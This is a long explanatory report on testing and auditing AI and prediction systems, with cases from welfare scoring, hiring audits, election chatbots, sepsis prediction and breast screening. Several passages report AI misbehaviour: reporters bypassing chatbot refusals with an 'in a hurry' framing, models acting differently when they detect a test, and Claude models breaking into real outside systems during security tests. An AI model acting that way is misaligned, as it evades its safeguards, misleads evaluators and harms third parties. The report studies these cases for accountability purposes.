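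Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020. In their framework, D(θ) stands for the data that arise once a model θ is in use, and Risk(θ, D(θ)) is the model's average error on those data. Before release, a tester has only D(φ), the data that arose under the existing system φ. The error after release therefore has two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

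The test measures the first part, and the part in brackets is the change that the release causes. Suppose 40% of the city's flags were wrong in the test. After release, applicants learn that a missing rent receipt raises the score, so people whose applications contain errors attach one. Now 55% of the flags are wrong. The test measured the 40% correctly, but the other 15 percentage points didn't exist until the city released the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats such changes by applicants as a form of performative prediction.

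More test data from the old system won't help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that, in general, one can't learn anything from the available data about how a different model would perform once deployed. Shadow mode doesn't help either, because it keeps the scores from influencing anyone. A pilot helps somewhat, but three months in one district may be too short for applicants to learn how the system works. Of the seven reasons, this one best answers the demand for better tests.

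Retraining on new data is the usual remedy, and sometimes it works. The 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, β how strongly the training signal reacts to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If the ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model, so at most an eighth remains after three rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge without these conditions. Earlier methods worked under less restrictive conditions but required the developer to deploy many models. For the city, each deployment would mean a round of investigations of real people.

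A stable model is the best choice for the data it helped to create, but it may not be a good model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber. If the city investigates only people with high scores, it finds errors only among them, and retraining on those findings strengthens the pattern.

The same problem limits audits of outputs. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a developer can always find predictions that stay calibrated even when they influence the outcomes. If such a model gives people a 30% risk, for example, about 30% of them have the outcome. This can hold within every group an auditor chooses to check. But he also proved that such predictions can be useless. Suppose a school's model gives every pupil a 50% risk of dropping out, the school offers everyone the same moderate help, and half of the pupils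 in every group drop out. The predictions are perfectly calibrated but don't help the school identify which pupils will leave. If the school had acted on different predictions, the outcomes might have been much easier to predict. An auditor can't tell whether this is true from the model's outputs and their results alone. The school would have to treat some pupils differently to find out.

### Changes after release

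Updates make test results out of date, as they do audit findings. The vendor may retrain the model or rewrite the prompt (the standing instructions that a language model receives with every request). The city may change its online form, so that an answer that used to arrive blank now arrives as a zero.

The vendor can address some of this by testing every new version before release, and it should. To catch changes that the vendor doesn't announce, the city could also send the same 500 old applications to the model each night and check whether the scores have changed. This would reveal a new model quickly, but not the change to the online form, because the old applications don't pass through the form. To detect that change, the city has to look at current inputs and outputs. For example, it could check whether the share of people flagged has jumped since the day the form changed.

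Better testing therefore deals with changes that somebody knows about and can measure in time, and continuous auditing is most useful for the rest. Auditors can't always determine whether accuracy has fallen, since the right answers may take months to arrive, but the city can use a sudden change in the flags to decide where to start looking.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Suppose a vendor tests a system 1,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out failure rates above about 0.3%, but a system with a rate just below that could still fail nearly 3,000 times in a million uses. The upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

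That is feasible for some systems. If a program can check a chatbot's answers, 300,000 trials may not take long. But each trial of the city's system requires an application with a known answer, and the vendor has only 2,000. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of future use. Stress tests on unusual cases don't meet that condition, so they can reveal a fault but not how often it will occur. More trials also don't help if a model can tell that it is being tested (an ability known as evaluation awareness) and behaves differently.

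The same arithmetic applies to an auditor, who can rule out only failure rates above 0.3% after reviewing 1,000 live outputs and finding nothing wrong. If the auditor reviews 1,000 outputs a month for a year without finding a failure, that limit falls to 3/12,000, or 0.025%. But the auditor can combine the months only if the system and its users haven't changed much, and change is one of the main reasons for auditing continuously. If a program can recognise the failure, as with a missing payment date, it can check every output, so no sampling is needed. For failures that only a person can recognise, a larger test before release may be just as informative as a year of reviews, provided the vendor can find enough realistic cases.

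### Who checks the audit

An automatic audit can be wrong. Minkkinen and colleagues warn of an infinite regress, in which one system audits the AI, another audits the first, and so on. They recommend keeping the auditing system simple and transparent, so that people can check it more easily than the AI. The city's rule that no district's rate may exceed 1.5 times the average meets this standard, since anyone with the figures can repeat the calculation. A second AI model that rated every decision for fairness could examine more of each case, but it would need its own tests and audits.

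Who operates the audit also matters. The collection by Chan and colleagues records the traditional objection that auditors who watch a process every day become part of how the company controls it, and so lose their independence. IBM's internal auditors developed monitoring systems and gradually persuaded the departments they audited to take over the systems. At AT&T, managers wanted the same kind of information as the auditors, and the company built them a second system on the same technology.

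Continuous audits of AI need constant access to the system, so Minkkinen and colleagues expect them to suit internal auditors better than external ones. The city's auditor would probably be an employee whose superiors chose the model and would be embarrassed by a bad result. If a district exceeds the limit, the employee can report it, but a superior can raise the limit the next morning without anyone outside the city government knowing.

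## The case for auditors from outside

People outside the city government would need their own figures to object to a raised limit. An organisation that audits itself chooses the norm, the data and what to publish, and it can use any of these choices to avoid a bad result without lying. For example, the city could compare districts but never ethnic groups, check who gets flagged but not who gets refused, or publish only the good months. Supporters of outside audits therefore want some of the evidence about a system's behaviour to come from people independent of both the city and the vendor.

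Diakopoulos thinks an internal audit can still be useful if the unit performing it has enough power and independence. If the product team audits its own product, he would rather call that an "evaluation" or "assurance". He doesn't claim that outside auditors guarantee accountability. Someone still has to act on their findings, and the audited company will usually contest them. The findings are harder to dismiss if the company can find few faults in the method.

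### How outsiders collect evidence

Outsiders rarely get to sample a system's internal logs, so they create inputs of their own or collect outputs from people who have them.

Suppose the city lets a campaign group submit 500 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the surname. The model flags both applications in 40 pairs and neither in 430. In 24 pairs it flags only the applicant with the foreign-sounding surname, and in 6 only the other applicant. If surnames made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 such tests, so the group has good evidence that the model responds to surnames. The group still doesn't know how many real applicants this harms, because it invented the applications. It would also miss a penalty for certain postcodes unless it varied the postcodes too.

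Auditors examine services that adapt to each user by opening test accounts, also called sock puppets. They give each account an invented location, history and set of interests, and record what the service shows it. This can reveal that a service treats two kinds of user differently, but a scripted account does not behave exactly like a person, and the company may recognise and block it.

Scraping means using a program to copy large numbers of web pages, such as job advertisements or search results. It is good for tracking how public outputs change over time or differ between places. It would be useless for auditing the city's model, because refusal letters don't appear on the web. In Europe, someone who scrapes personal data usually takes on the legal duties of a data controller.

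In a data donation, users hand over their own records. Diakopoulos considers this better evidence than simulated users because it captures what people actually experienced. But the people who volunteer may not be representative. If one in five people who were refused benefits donates their decision letter, but only one in twenty people who were granted benefits does, the ratio of refusals to approvals among the donated letters will be four times the true ratio.

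Interviews can explain problems that the other methods only detect. A caseworker might admit to refusing every flagged application on busy days, which no set of scores would reveal. But a dozen interviews can't establish how often this happens, and people misremember or protect themselves.

### Seven chatbots and the voting deadlines

Chatbots are among the easiest systems for outsiders to audit because anyone can ask them questions. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR on a test conducted before the November 2026 midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), putting voters' questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews.

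Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. For one Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

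Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of the research through the developer interface, or API, which software companies use to send questions to a model without going through the website. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers by both routes and found them comparable. That is a reasonable answer, but IFPG made the comparison internally, so readers can't check it. Asking every question by both routes on the same day and publishing both sets of answers would settle the matter.

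The same problem had arisen in January 2024, when about 50 experts rated five models' answers to election questions. The organisers conceded in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. The drop from a half to 13.9% isn't clear evidence of progress, because the questions, the models and the raters were all different.

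NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter and asked five chatbots about New York races. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. The reporters got around most refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. None gave a list to the independent.

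OpenAI complained that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. That is a good objection to any claim about how often voters receive such lists, which a handful of scripted conversations can't measure, but a poor one to the finding that the refusals were easy to get around. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, said of a rule against recommending candidates that "it has to work every time". Anthropic said that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of a sample of US Claude conversations from one week in September, a figure that outsiders could not have calculated and cannot check.

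Answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a research team that is studying this but considers it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

An error rate is also hard to judge without a comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines. The chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, and one expert said a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". The voting figures would be easier to judge alongside the error rate of people looking up the same deadlines on an ordinary search engine.

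### New York City's audit law

Job applicants can't question the software that screens them, so New York City requires outside audits. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to substantially assist or replace human decisions about hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

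The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio for women is 0.70. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

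For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. An employer with no report on its website may not use such a tool, may believe that its managers make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse figures also had more reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

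In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) quotes the review as calling enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. The 17 instances are unproven, but the gap is too large to attribute to borderline cases.

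Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list the causes as inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little enforcement started by the department itself and inadequate checks of the bias audits. Relying on complaints suits this law particularly poorly because applicants who never learn that software rejected them won't know to complain. The employers that hide their tools most completely therefore attract the fewest complaints. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

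### METR's reviews of Anthropic

New York's auditors usually work from selection figures that employers or vendors supply. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, has had much deeper access to one company, Anthropic, which publishes risk reports on its own models. METR reviews parts of these reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

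In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using an internal version of the report that included material withheld from the public. Their best guess was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some of the withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public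 evidence suggested, a judgement readers of the public version could not have reached.

Anthropic had the right to redact or veto this review and did neither. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own document, which was a more serious limitation. They could spot weak reasoning in it, but they had little chance of finding an incident that Anthropic had missed or left out.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests that mistakenly had internet access. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, its staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million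 transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as severe, though this result depends on Claude's ability to judge transcripts of Claude. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it might not have done so as soon if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for an outsider.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment at the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto what the team publishes but can still require some redactions.

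It used that power in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

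The deeper access still gave the public information that Anthropic's public report left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just under 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording wasn't false, but it gave readers little idea of how close the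 judgment was.

### Access, secrets and money

Outside auditors often see too little to judge a system, as critics say, but how much they need to see depends on the question. Anyone can check whether a chatbot gives the correct voting deadline. Diakopoulos notes that access to a model's internal parameters helps in finding out whether further training would remove its safeguards. If a company has built its product on another company's model, an auditor may need access from both. When companies refuse, the law can sometimes compel them, and data protection authorities in the EU have powers to inspect.

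Companies also have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety evidence private. Malicious people could use it, and some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on such private judgement. In her view, talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't criticise and improve the methods.

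Cotra's objection matters less for the city. The norm there is simple, and an auditor could publish each district's flag rate and the share of flags that were correct without helping a competitor or a fraudster. But dishonest applicants could use the exact list of features that raise a score. Trade secrets are a much better reason to withhold a system's design than its results.

The hardest objection concerns who pays the auditor and who can dismiss them. Under Local Law 144, the auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports too many bad ratios may not get hired again. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But evaluators can also have social ties. METR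 has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because accountants with such ties would have to step aside, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will.

METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't simply protect the company. But it might have been harsher with a company whose staff it didn't know. Anthropic also granted METR's access voluntarily and could end it after an unwelcome report.

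### Do outside audits change behaviour?

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more honestly, and their plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. The regulator could also punish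 the plants, a power that most people who audit AI lack.

The closest equivalent in AI is a follow-up test of face analysis software. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for three companies' products, which guessed a person's sex from a photograph and did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested new versions on the same photographs. All three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies the original audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for that group. This suggests that public naming helped. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have improved too, and the three named companies knew which photographs the first audit had used.

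Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic said it had updated Claude's default instructions for requests for voting advice. IFPG could do a similar follow-up to the voting test by repeating October's questions before the next election, mixed with new ones that no company has seen. If the chatbots improved only on the old questions, the companies probably fixed individual answers. If they improved on both, the cause could still be better models that the companies would have released anyway, so IFPG would also need to compare them with chatbots it had tested but not named in public.

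For a stronger experiment, the city could choose half of its districts at random for an outside audit with published results, audit the other half privately, and compare the two after a year. It should compare how many people in each half had their payments delayed when they had done nothing wrong, provided that investigators were still finding as many of the real errors. The number of published reports would be a poor measure of whether the audits worked.

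## Do tests predict results in the field? Evidence from prediction and decision systems

People use test results to forecast how a system will perform after release. If a vendor reports that 60% of its model's flags were correct in testing, a city using the model will expect about 60% to be correct next year. Anyone with the right data can check this forecast by measuring the same percentage in use, but organisations seldom publish both figures. The cases below are among the best documented, but they were not chosen to represent all AI systems.

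### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a system much like the one the hypothetical city wants to buy. Smart Check scored each welfare application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and sent those scoring above 0.56 for further investigation. Investigators could ask for bank statements or visit people at home. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a problem in a larger share of them.

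The city opened the project to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Data protection law kept it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that city officials ran on the real data, sending back the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The arrangement required some trust, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce all of its own earlier figures.

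The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated four rates for this original model:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
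| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rates are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch ones, so the model's fairness depends on which rate is used. Amsterdam chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

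To correct this, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. In the standard method, each combination of nationality and error status gets a weight equal to the share of cases it would have if nationality and errors were unrelated, divided by its actual share. Suppose the records show errors for 240 of 400 non-Western applicants and 300 of 600 Western applicants, or 54% overall. Non-Western applicants get a weight of 0.9 if they have an error and 1.15 if they don't, while Western applicants get 1.08 if they have an error and 0.92 if they don't. After weighting, both groups have an error rate of 54%, so the model is less likely to treat them differently.

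The correction appeared to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests showed the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the MIT Technology Review article. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a live pilot. The bias came back in the opposite direction:

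| More likely to be wrongly flagged | Caseworkers, before the model | Original model | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Neither | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations had increased, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem had barely changed. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants.

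Amsterdam's own evaluation was more favourable. According to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on how the pilot was run. The MIT Technology Review article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, and that comparison is weak evidence that the model was better.

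The two accounts of bias differ less than they seem to. The journalists measured a difference, and the city doubted that it could draw a conclusion from it. Whether 1,600 applications are enough to draw one depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men, a difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than a third of such pilots. If the model wrongly flagged 220 women and 180 men, also a difference of 22%, chance would produce such a gap in at most about one pilot in twenty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. That doubt is a good reason to stop a system whose flags can lead investigators to visit people's homes, even without proof of discrimination.

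### Why the pilot differed from the tests

The excess of flags is the easier result to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas the old process had flagged only about 7% of people. The rates for the original model imply a similar mix, with about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserving investigation. A cut-off that suits such data will flag too many people when most applications are in order. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

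A higher cut-off wouldn't explain why the bias reversed, but reweighting might, because it can move errors from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a minority in which 13.5% of people had a condition, against 10% of everyone else. After reweighting, the model missed 6 percentage points more of the minority's cases, or about 82 more people per 10,000. The gap between the groups shrank, but about three-quarters of that improvement came from doing worse for the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

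Something similar happened in Amsterdam, where the original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city hadn't checked for this. Neither finding explains why wrong flags were balanced across nationalities before the pilot but not during it. Ionescu and colleagues simulated missed cases with accurate labels and a stable population, whereas Amsterdam's problem was wrong flags on new applicants.

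The problem may also lie in the labels, since the city admitted that deciding which applications were "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement. The groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot were the same ones that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often in the past. That could be a coincidence, or the staff who judged the pilot's flags may have applied different standards from the experts who judged the earlier ones. The city could check by giving both teams the same 200 applications, with names and nationalities removed, and comparing their answers.

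The sequence of tests also had a gap. The first trial, on recent applications, exposed the original model's bias. Once the city had changed the model to remove that bias, those applications could no longer serve as an independent test of the new version. A second trial without consequences, on applications not used in the correction, might have revealed the reversal before anyone was investigated because of it.

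### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US company that makes patient-record software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC (the ranking score from the Toronto trial, where 0.5 is no better than chance) of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

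Much of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria for whether and when a patient became septic. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that one of the study's authors said Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had used an imprecise definition. A better test based on the same codes would have had the same problem.

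The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well on a test by flagging infections that doctors already suspect, which gives them no earlier warning.

Results at some other hospitals differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside evaluations of the first version. The lowest score was slightly worse than a coin toss, and the highest matched Epic's best figure. The developer's number was right for some hospitals, but a buyer had no way of knowing which ones.

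Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals could adjust to their own past patients. Its internal tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had switched to the new version. They set the cut-off at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

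| Second version in use | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the developer's forecast held up, and three of the four systems scored within or above Epic's range. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site. The old version, running silently, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

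Even an accurate AUROC leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases. The exclusions in the last row of the table matter even more. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before they had one. Of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan, the model could score about 70 in time and would catch 60% of those, or 42. At Emory, it would catch about 54 of every 100.

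Doctors saw the new version's alerts during the study, which may have inflated its measured performance. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. They also can't tell how the model would have done without local adjustment, because all four sites had adjusted it. The adjustment may be one reason the forecast was so much better this time.

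### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Developers had tested AI readers on stored images for years before anyone ran a large trial. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2021) used software to score 9,581 Swedish examinations from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. If radiologists had skipped every examination with a score of 5 or less, they would have had 53% less reading to do but missed 7 of the 68 cancers. The software was good at identifying low-risk images, but not good enough to read them without a radiologist.

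The MASAI trial in Sweden used the same kind of software more cautiously. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which one radiologist read the examinations the software scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reported that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false positives barely rose, from 1.4% to 1.5%.

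Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, since some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and may have been missed at the first reading. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test only whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%, and the result ruled that out.

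The PRAIM study in Germany allows a more direct comparison with an earlier test. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig and colleagues (2022) simulated dividing the work between software and radiologists, using stored German mammograms. The software labelled clearly normal examinations, warned about very suspicious ones, and left the rest to the radiologists. In the simulation, this raised the share of cancers found by 2.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and slightly reduced false alarms. The software handled 63% of the examinations.

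Eisemann and colleagues (2025) then studied this approach in 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists who used the AI system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 for those who didn't, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The software labelled about 57% of the examinations normal. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random.

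The simulation correctly predicted an increase in cancer detection but underestimated its size. An improvement from 87% to 89.6% means about 3% more cancers found, while PRAIM found nearly 18% more. Part of the reason may be that the old records contain only the cancers that radiologists found and those that surfaced later. If the software marks a real tumour that nobody ever followed up, the simulation counts it as a false alarm. In live use, a radiologist can take a second look and order a biopsy. Tests on old data can therefore underestimate a system as well as overestimate it.

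Several features of breast screening probably made the tests useful. A biopsy settles whether a woman has cancer without relying on the software or on one reader's opinion of the image. Screening programmes take standard views of each breast and invite the same age groups year after year. The German simulation tested the software together with the radiologists, in nearly the arrangement the sites later used. And a woman who learns how the software works can't change her mammogram in response, the way a benefits applicant can change a form.

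Even so, results from one clinic don't automatically carry over to another. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, ran a commercial system on stored images from a British programme. With the cut-off set in advance, it would have recalled 48% of women, compared with about 5% in normal practice. Adjusting the cut-off brought this down to 13%. Recalls also roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, although the AI system hadn't changed.

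### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, tested its system in simulation before most of its customers rode in it. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon and colleagues (2021) recreated 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8%, in which another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind, were unchanged.

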